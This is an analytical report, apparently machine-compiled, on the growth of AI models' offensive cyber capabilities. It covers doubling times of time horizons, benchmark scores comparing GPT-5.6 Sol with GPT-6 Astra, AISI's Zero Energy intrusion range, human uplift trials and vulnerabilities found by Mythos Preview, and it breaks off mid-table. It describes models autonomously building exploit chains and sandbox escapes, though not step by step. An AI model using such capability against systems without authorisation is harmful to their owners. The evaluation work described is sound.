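Six minutes was probably too low, because Peters estimated times for other CTF tasks mainly from Cybench's times, which were set by the fastest teams. He conceded that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

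An error like that doesn't necessarily distort the trend. If every human time is too short by a factor of three, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and the doubling time does not change. Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more harmful. If the human times are too high for long tasks but right for short ones, progress looks faster than it is.

### How fast cyber time horizons have grown

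The table converts the main published doubling times into yearly growth.

| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
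| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

A few months' difference in doubling time has a large effect over two years. Horizons that double every 8 months grow eightfold in that time, while horizons that double every 4.7 months grow about 34-fold. AISI's estimate went from 8 months to 4.7 in three months, and AISI does not explain how much of the change came from newer models and how much from choices such as where to start the trend.

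AISI tested whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving models out one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The range is narrow, but it reflects only the choice of models, not the choice of tasks, the human times or the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

The human completion times are a particular concern because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timed results for the six longest tasks, so their times are the least reliable, and the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks.

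Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate AI models' 50% horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the two 2026 models were above both of Lyptus's trend lines, including the steeper one fitted to models released since 2024.

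Those horizons apply to a budget of two million tokens per task. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, raising the budget fivefold increased the horizon as much as ten months of progress would.

Lyptus's researchers take this as a sign that they are still underestimating the rate of progress. They are right only if older models gain less from a bigger budget than newer ones do. If every model's horizon rose by the same factor, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, which supports Lyptus's interpretation. AISI's own doubling time might therefore be shorter with a larger budget, but AISI can't easily check this because the suite is too easy for the latest models without the token limit.

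### When the longest tasks are too short

In May, AISI placed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above both its November and February trends, but it couldn't tell how far above because its narrow suite was almost saturated. The data fit a horizon of one day about as well as a horizon of several days.

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that can reliably solve 80% of the eight-hour tasks AISI might have chosen, and can never solve the rest, would still have a 26% chance of getting six it can solve. If it could solve only 61%, the chance would be about 5%. Repeating each task many times removes the luck within a task, but the result still depends on which tasks AISI picked.

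AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Ho and colleagues' simulations give a reason to be cautious about declaring a new trend early. Their method usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated progress was steady. In real scores on the general index, the method detected that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024. That change appeared across many models over more than a year, which is much stronger evidence than two releases in the same month.

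### Do the trends confirm one another?

AISI, Lyptus and Epoch AI all find that cyber ability is rising fast and that the newest models are above trend. Because they share much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were separate.

The June Cyber-ECI includes AISI's CTF results and ranges, as well as results that Lyptus produced on two older benchmarks, InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash. 4o4 AI lists seven benchmarks in Lyptus's study. Judging by their names, six are also at least partly in the Cyber-ECI: InterCode-CTF, NL2Bash, Cybench, CVE-Bench, CyberGym and the NYU collection from which OpenAI took its CTF tasks. A faulty task or leaked solution in any of these could push both trends in the same direction.

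All three series also measure mostly the same models, from a few developers. If one developer trains a model heavily on hacking puzzles, its scores will probably rise in every series. The improvement may be real, but the three rises are not independent evidence of it.

AISI and METR make a better pair because METR's tasks cover software engineering in general and the two organisations have separate human times. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's published results, close to AISI's own 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) credits the 4.2-month figure to METR. Adding Mythos Preview to the METR data shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months.

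Even so, the agreement might come partly from the method. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating the capabilities index and time horizons as confirmation of each other (the y is the vertical axis of a progress chart). Both show faster progress from 2024, but the post argues that this may be an artefact of measurement, because the benchmarks aren't independent of the models they measure. Researchers tend to build tests that suit current models, and developers then train models to do well on that kind of test. Both methods rely heavily on short tasks with automatic scoring, which are the easiest to build and to train on.

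The objection applies more to the exact rates than to the direction of the trend. A change in the kind of test could plausibly shorten a doubling time from 8 months to 5, but it is much less likely to explain a rise from 30-second tasks to three-hour tasks, a factor of about 360. Models also finish attacks on AISI's ranges that no model could finish in 2025, and AISI leaves the ranges out of its time horizons because it has only two.

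### What a single number hides

In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 with the best closed models. GLM-5.2 was then the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in AISI's cyber tests. On narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer attacks in AISI's ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. An index that combined these tests might put GLM-5.2 five or six months behind, which would overstate its lag on narrow tasks and understate it on long attacks. The Decoder gives Lyptus's single estimate of the lag between open and closed models as 5.7 months, which is between AISI's two figures.

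The general index has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that involves images, than their overall ability predicted. They say that giving each model a single ability score is a simplification, which they chose because nobody had tested the approach much. It predicts scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but not for models that specialise in one skill, which may include a model trained for hacking.

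An index also leaves out skills that nobody has a good test for. The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. If those private results are right, Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at finding vulnerabilities, but the Cyber-ECI has little data that could show this improvement.

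The index also leaves out price and speed. If a new model matched its predecessor's scores at a tenth of the cost, the index would not change, even though an attacker targeting a thousand companies would benefit greatly. A time horizon, by contrast, can rise just because the tester spends more, unless the tester fixes the budget.

Combined trends are most useful as a check on the separate scores when comparing two models. If one model is six months ahead on an index, the next step is to see which tests account for its lead. An index is also easier to update than a time horizon. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Epoch AI can add such a test to its index once enough models have taken it. To include the same challenges in a time horizon, somebody would first have to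 measure how long each one takes a human expert, which could mean days of paid work per task for the hardest ones.

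## How large was the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability in its risk framework. OpenAI's strongest earlier model for cyber work was GPT-5.6 Sol. These two are easier to compare than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because one developer made both and OpenAI, Irregular and AISI each ran both on the same tests. The size of the step still varies greatly from test to test. Astra was hardly better than Sol at Irregular's short evasion tasks, but in every full run it completed an AISI cyber range that Sol never completed.

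The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, and the evaluators' reports. The sources agree wherever they overlap.

| Test and measure | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, capabilities shown in five attempts | OpenAI | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 | 1.3 | No finite value |
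| ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from June–August 2026 | OpenAI | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% | 33.5 (27.5) | 7.1 (3.4) | 2.40 (1.59) |
| ExploitGym, assigned vulnerability exploited | OpenAI | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| SEC-bench Pro, vulnerabilities found | OpenAI | 79.1% | 85.4% | 6.3 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| SRE-Bench, programs reverse engineered in one attempt | OpenAI | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 | 1.6 | 1.76 |
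| Sandbox Bench, targets exploited | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 40.9 | 10 | 2.86 |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | Irregular | 27% | 59% | 32 | 2.2 | 1.36 |
| Atomic Challenges, vulnerability research and exploitation | Irregular | 85% | 100% | 15 | 1.2 | No finite value |
| Atomic Challenges, network attacks | Irregular | 94% | 100% | 6 | 1.1 | No finite value |
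| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Irregular | 51% | 52% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Zero Energy, completed runs that succeeded | AISI | None | 11 of 11 | 100 | No finite value | No finite value |

FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, SRE-Bench and the rebuilt ExploitBench left both models plenty of room to score higher or lower. On these four tests, Astra's odds of success were 3.5 to 5.8 times Sol's, using Sol's better score on the rebuilt ExploitBench. That range is probably the fairest short summary of the step between the two models.

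ExploitGym seems to contradict it, because the odds there rose by a factor of only 1.7. But some of its tasks are probably impossible. At Epoch AI's assumed maximum of 65%, Astra's odds on the solvable tasks were 2.1 times Sol's. If the maximum is 50%, they were 3.6 times Sol's, which is in line with the other tests. The assumed maximum matters much more now than it did for the lower scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. (OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks instead of 898, kept offline and without a time limit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the ones from May.)

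On CyScenarioBench, Astra's gain of 1.36 in log-odds looks less unusual next to OpenAI's earlier models, because it is only slightly larger than the gain of 1.27 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Sol had barely improved on GPT-5.5, although Irregular has since cut the set from 11 scenarios to 10. Sol also wasn't the best earlier model on this test. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would reduce Astra's lead from 32 points to about 22. The choice of earlier model matters less on ExploitGym, because OpenAI gives Mythos 5.1 almost the same score as Sol, 30.4%.

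### Why did Astra score 100% on one ExploitBench and 39% on another?

OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 V8 vulnerabilities. If the model runs its own code in any attempt, it earns full credit for that vulnerability. Otherwise, it earns credit for the share of the 16 capabilities it showed across its attempts. Astra's 100% therefore means it ran its own code at least once on every vulnerability.

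Astra's score of 100% doesn't mean that it is fully reliable, because a model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts at each vulnerability would have about a two-in-three chance of getting the same score.

OpenAI also suspects that contamination inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit for the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different V8 vulnerability and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench gave credit for this, so the problem lies partly in its scoring. ExploitGym's judge, by contrast, is supposed to reject an exploit that uses the wrong vulnerability.

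To see how Astra would do without such memories, OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities from 13 stable Chrome releases. All 20 became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra scored 39.0%.

Contamination may not explain the whole fall of 61 points, because the rebuilt test is also harder. The original uses V8 on its own, with whatever defences each version supports. In the new one, the model must also run its own code in official releases of Chrome for Linux. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow this, in which case no model could reach 100%.

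The scoring probably changed too. The rebuilt test measures how often a model runs its own code, and its percentages look like averages over repeated attempts. A count of vulnerabilities exploited at least once would be a whole number, but 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, and Sol's two scores work out to 1.1 and 2.3. Ten attempts at each vulnerability, or 200 in all, would fit all three figures.

The change in scoring could explain most of the fall or none of it. If Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each vulnerability on every attempt, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts, but if it always succeeded on the same 39%, extra attempts would not raise its score.

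ExploitGym's vulnerabilities are also old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data, yet Astra scores only 42.4% on them, with no partial credit. This is close to its result on OpenAI's test of new vulnerabilities. The match may be a coincidence, since ExploitGym covers much more than V8. Still, it suggests that harder tasks and stricter scoring explain more of the fall than contamination does. Contamination did play some part, as OpenAI's example shows, but measuring how much would require scoring the original 41 vulnerabilities in the same way as the new 20.

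However, contamination is a poor explanation for Astra's lead over Sol. The lead in log-odds was larger on new vulnerabilities than on ExploitGym or SEC-bench Pro, which both use older ones. If Astra had only remembered more old vulnerabilities, the two models should have scored about the same on new ones.

OpenAI's announcement reports a score of 5.5% for Sol, which makes Astra seven times as successful. According to a footnote, Sol scored this low because of the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and it reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Compared with that score, Astra is 3.4 times as successful. Doing more within 300 turns is a real advantage, but it is one of efficiency, so the factor of seven overstates Astra's lead in skill. The benchmark also has only 20 vulnerabilities, so each one is worth five percentage points.

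SRE-Bench gives further evidence that the gain is real. It tests whether a model can work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. The benchmark's creators derived them from 19 programs that they had developed privately, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. A program counts as solved when the model meets six objectives. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol, and it used about a quarter as many output tokens. However, many of the programs are versions of one another, so the results are less independent than those from 262 unrelated programs would be. SRE-Bench also tests only reverse engineering, which is one part of finding a vulnerability.

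SEC-bench Pro, the test closest to finding vulnerabilities in source code, shows one of the smallest gains. It covers 183 known vulnerabilities in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. OpenAI found that the public grading software could not always identify which flaw had caused a crash, which limited scores. It therefore had a second agent examine each solution. This makes the new scores more trustworthy, but Sol already scored 79.1%, so Astra may have had little room to improve.

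### Real targets with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber avoids most of these problems by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model a verifiable security objective, such as changing data it should not be able to change, but does not plant a vulnerability or prescribe a route. The model may need to find a zero-day, or it may be able to use a known vulnerability that still works in a realistic configuration. In one challenge, Astra found a way for a phone app to alter or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them.

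Irregular sorts the challenges into four levels by predicted difficulty. This is how the two models did:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.35 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.89 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.14 |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved. Astra improved by far the most on the Easy ones, which suggests that its main advance was becoming reliable on targets that Irregular expected to be weak.

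The difficulty predictions were not very accurate, at least for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Solving a "Hard" challenge is therefore weaker evidence of exceptional skill than the label implies. Seven Elite challenges are also too few to establish much, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 5% of the time. Nobody planted flaws in the targets, so some challenges may have no solution, and a failure may mean either that the model was too weak or that the target had no flaw to exploit.

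Later versions of the benchmark may also be harder, because Irregular is reporting the zero-days Astra found to the makers of the affected products, who will presumably fix them. A future model could therefore be more capable than Astra and still score lower. Irregular avoided this problem by running Sol and Astra on the same snapshot of the benchmark. A fair comparison between Astra and the next model would also require a shared snapshot.

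Irregular writes that Astra showed its largest improvement over Sol on FrontierCyber. This is true if improvement means the ratio of success rates, which was 2.5 on FrontierCyber and 2.2 on CyScenarioBench. In percentage points and in log-odds, the gain was larger on CyScenarioBench. The evidence from FrontierCyber is stronger because it has 226 challenges, compared with ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

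OpenAI's Sandbox Bench also uses real vulnerabilities, all but one of them zero-days, in software that isolates programs, reads files or controls network traffic inside a company. Astra exploited 10 of the 22 targets and Sol exploited one. If the models were equally good, a gap this large in Astra's favour would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. But OpenAI does not explain how it found the zero-days, and the test would favour Astra if a version of Astra helped find them.

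OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits for the browser, including an escape from its sandbox. The experts then noticed that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploits to that release. It produced a working exploit for the kernel within 12 hours.

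These results appear to conflict with Irregular's, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did exploit a browser's JavaScript engine in FrontierCyber, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off. Differences in resources may explain the conflict, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents and use the web, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". In any case, OpenAI reports no matching attempt by Sol, so its results show what Astra can do but not how much it improved on Sol.

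### Zero Energy

The most dramatic comparison comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. It describes AISI's hardest cyber range so far, which both models had already beaten. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, in mid-November.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The network has three separately managed Windows environments, for corporate work, administration and research. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines.

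The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not build in a route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a report that the review found no complete route.

Each model started on a machine with attack tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's Windows systems. AISI told the models to recover the password hash for the research environment's main administrator account, and gave them no hints or internet access. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that can itself work as a credential.

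| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run made the headlines, but it was about three times as fast as the median.

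AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had already been raising its forecasts throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

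AISI was also surprised to see the models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which they had not done on its earlier ranges. This is a reason to think that Astra has new abilities and isn't just more reliable at the old ones.

However, the range was easier than AISI intended. An error in a router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first taking over one of the company's outward-facing computers. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. If Sol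 had the same easier start, the error doesn't undermine the comparison between the models, because Sol still failed.

AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment, and the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled.

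No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. This matters especially for Astra, because evasion is the one skill in Irregular's tests that did not improve. The NCSC cautioned that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI, however, calls its results a lower limit on ability and thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

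### From no successful runs to all of them

The jump from 0% to 100% shows that Zero Energy is too hard for Sol and within reach of Astra. It doesn't show how far Sol fell short or how much harder a task Astra could handle, so the improvement could be small or large.

The results fit steps of very different sizes. If Sol had ten attempts and a true success rate of 5%, it would fail every time with a probability of 60%. If Astra's true rate were 95%, it would succeed in 11 runs out of 11 with a probability of 57%. If the true rates were instead 0.1% and 99.9%, the same results would be almost certain. The step is 5.9 in log-odds in the first case and 13.8 in the second. Astra's 11 successes out of 11 rule out a true rate below about 76% at the usual 5% level, but they set no upper limit on it.

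The measured size of the step also depends on how difficult AISI made the range. On a much easier or much harder range, the two models might have tied. A series of ranges of closely spaced difficulty would measure the step much better, as would a record of how far Sol got before it failed.

The same problem affects comparisons with Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be right, but the article compares Astra's result on Zero Energy with Mythos Preview's on The Last Ones. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, Zero Energy can show that the best available result has improved greatly since April, but not which developer's models would pass.

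### What falling cost still measures

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time and cost 61% less. Time and cost can still show improvement after the success rate reaches 100%.

These figures are also easier to interpret than usual. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so the fall from $429 to $168 comes entirely from cheaper runs. Across its three suites, Irregular estimates that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, both because Astra failed less often and because its successful runs on FrontierCyber were substantially cheaper.

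If AISI had capped spending at $300 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have completed at least half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra fewer than half. The difference in cost would then have appeared as a clear gap in success rates, instead of the tie that AISI reported.

Cost depends on prices as well as ability, though. Irregular's estimate assumes that both models cost the same per token, so it only compares how many tokens they used. If the developer charged three times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, the saving would disappear. AISI's costs are based on public prices, which a developer can change without changing the model.

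The token total is also a poor measure of how much new work GPT-6.2 Astra did. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens at roughly $2.30 per million, while OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are similar, most of its tokens must have been earlier text that it reread at a discount.

Sol never succeeded on the Zero Energy range, so it has no cost per success there. We can use that metric to measure the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on this range, but not from Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

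## What does a higher benchmark score say about help to attackers?

AISI's tests on Zero Energy showed what the Astra models could do on their own. Help Net Security notes that the tests did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Most cyber benchmarks don't measure this either. They compare one model with another, but network defenders need to know what attackers can do now that they couldn't do before.

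The usual name for that difference is uplift. For a particular attacker with a particular goal,

uplift = chance of success with the new model − chance of success with the best alternative

The best alternative is whatever the attacker would otherwise use. When chatbots were new, that meant a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. For a new model version, it also includes the previous version, rival models and any open-weight model the attacker can download. A new version may therefore add little uplift even if AI as a whole adds a lot.

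Some evaluators use benchmark scores as a stand-in for uplift. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish uplift, where AI helps a human attacker, from autonomy, where AI carries out the attack itself. But they estimate uplift by having AI agents solve Cybench puzzles with no person involved, which tests autonomy on short tasks.

### The same gain for two attackers

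Scores and uplift are only loosely connected, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack has two parts: building an exploit, and everything else, such as reaching the target and avoiding notice. Attackers build the exploit using their own skill or the model, whichever is better. In both cases below, a new model raises the score on the relevant exploit benchmark from 20% to 80%.

| Target | Attacker | Own success at the exploit | Success at the rest | Whole attack, old model | Whole attack, new model | Uplift |
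|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, unpatched software | Novice | 5% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Old, unpatched software | Expert | 90% | 90% | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| Hardened browser | Novice | 0% | 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.2 points |
| Hardened browser | Expert | 10% | 90% | 18% | 72% | 54 points |

The expert doesn't need help with old software, although the model may save time, which the formula doesn't include. The novice gets an excellent browser exploit but can rarely use it. Even so, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the success rate could matter if enough people try, since ten thousand such attempts would produce 120 more successful attacks.

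The uplift also depends on what the novice could use instead. If an open-weight model already scored 70% on the benchmark for old software, the novice would succeed 35% of the time without the new model, and the uplift would shrink from 30 points to 5. The developer could still truthfully report a gain of 60 points over its own previous model.

### Experiments with people

The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and compare them with people who don't have it. Few researchers have done this for hacking, and the two main experiments both used models that are now old.

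*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Participants spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Meta's Llama 3 405B. The non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, though none finished either challenge. The experts completed 6% fewer, and neither difference was statistically significant.

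Everyone used the model second, so practice in the first hour may explain some of the non-experts' gain. Some sessions also overlapped with scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which could have hidden a benefit. A crossover experiment, in which people work both with and without the model in varying order, would control for the practice effect. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes one for defenders, which aims to test 60 freelance developers on repairing vulnerabilities.

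RAND, an American research institute, ran the largest controlled trial so far, which AISI commissioned (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three multi-step attacks covering networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

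The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Much of the novices' benefit came at the start of an attack, where AI seems to have given them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences could also be due to chance.

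AI may still have helped, even though the difference was not significant. If novices made up half of the participants, only about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small, an 18-point gap could easily arise by chance, and the trial could reliably detect only a true difference of around 30 points or more.

RAND's control group had no AI at all, so the trial measured the total benefit of AI, not the benefit of a newer version. To measure the uplift from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, researchers would have to give Sol to the control group. What the control group receives can greatly affect the measured uplift. For example, in a virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the researchers gave participants the paper that described the method, which they think probably reduced the uplift.

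RAND's results were out of date before they were published. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues ran the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

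This strongly suggests that a novice could now complete attacks that were out of reach with a 2025 chatbot, but it is an inference, because researchers, not novices, ran the agent. Some of the speed may also be misleading, because in at least one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

The change from chatbots to agents may have mattered as much as the improvement in models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. The participants were often the main obstacle, because they wrote poor prompts and left out necessary context. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same puzzles. The best agent would have come second overall and cost $96 to run. The study had no group without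 AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it shows that a person with a chatbot may get much less out of a model than an agent does.

Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that in another contest, with 36 challenges over three days, experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. Teams that brought AI agents probably differed from the others in other ways too, although the organiser, Hack The Box, calls this a controlled comparison.

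This result and RAND's could both be right, though they seem opposed. RAND's novices gained most on the easiest attack, where technical participants needed less help. Experience becomes more valuable on harder tasks because somebody has to direct the agent and check its work. The invented example above shows the same pattern.

Anthropic claims that non-experts can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. None of these experiments tested that claim or compared people using an old model with people using its successor.

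### What Mythos Preview found in real software

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from defenders. Epoch AI counted vulnerabilities rated High or Critical at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Both counts will probably rise, because vulnerabilities take time to appear in public records.

Mozilla fixed 423 security vulnerabilities in Firefox in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of vulnerability.

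The surge in spending under Project Glasswing, rather than the model's ability, could explain much of the rise in these numbers. If a program contains 100 vulnerabilities and each scan has a 2% chance of finding any given one, ten scans would find about 18 and 100 scans about 87. Spending ten times as much would therefore produce almost five times as many findings, a bigger rise than the one at the 21 organisations.

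Besides the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed another 152 in April. If the 15-month comparison counts vulnerabilities in the same way, those 152 alone are more than five times the earlier monthly average. Mozilla was probably searching harder, using other tools, or working through a backlog.

To separate the model's effect from that of the money spent, someone would have to give an older model the same code, budget and people to check its reports. Curl comes closer to such a test than Firefox does, because other AI tools had already searched it. Mythos Preview's only confirmed finding in curl was the low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Those tools had found a dozen or more vulnerabilities, though he concedes that these may have been easier to find.

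On curl, the model's advantage over the available alternatives was small. But curl has a narrow purpose, and an operating system or browser gives an attacker many more places to look. The result might also have been different for software that nobody had searched so thoroughly.

Counts like these also measure help to defenders rather than attackers, since attackers can no longer use a vulnerability once everyone has installed the fix. But the counts do suggest that an attacker with the same model and budget could have found many of these vulnerabilities first.

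### Could other models have found them?

Restricting Mythos Preview would do less to hold attackers back if cheaper models could have found the same vulnerabilities. Several security companies have tested whether they could, mainly on two vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. One was a fairly simple buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, and the other was the subtle 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

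Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests by AISLE, the start-up behind the claim about small open models. AISLE picked out the relevant code, explained some of its context and asked eight models, most of them small or open-weight, to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt pointed towards the relevant part of the code.

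In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, gave models less help. It ran eight tests each on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. The prompt told them to find the vulnerability in a whole file. None correctly identified either of the two flaws, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Vidoc Security tried a middle course, with a workflow that splits files into smaller pieces for the model to review.

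| Experiment | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The relevant code, with context or hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
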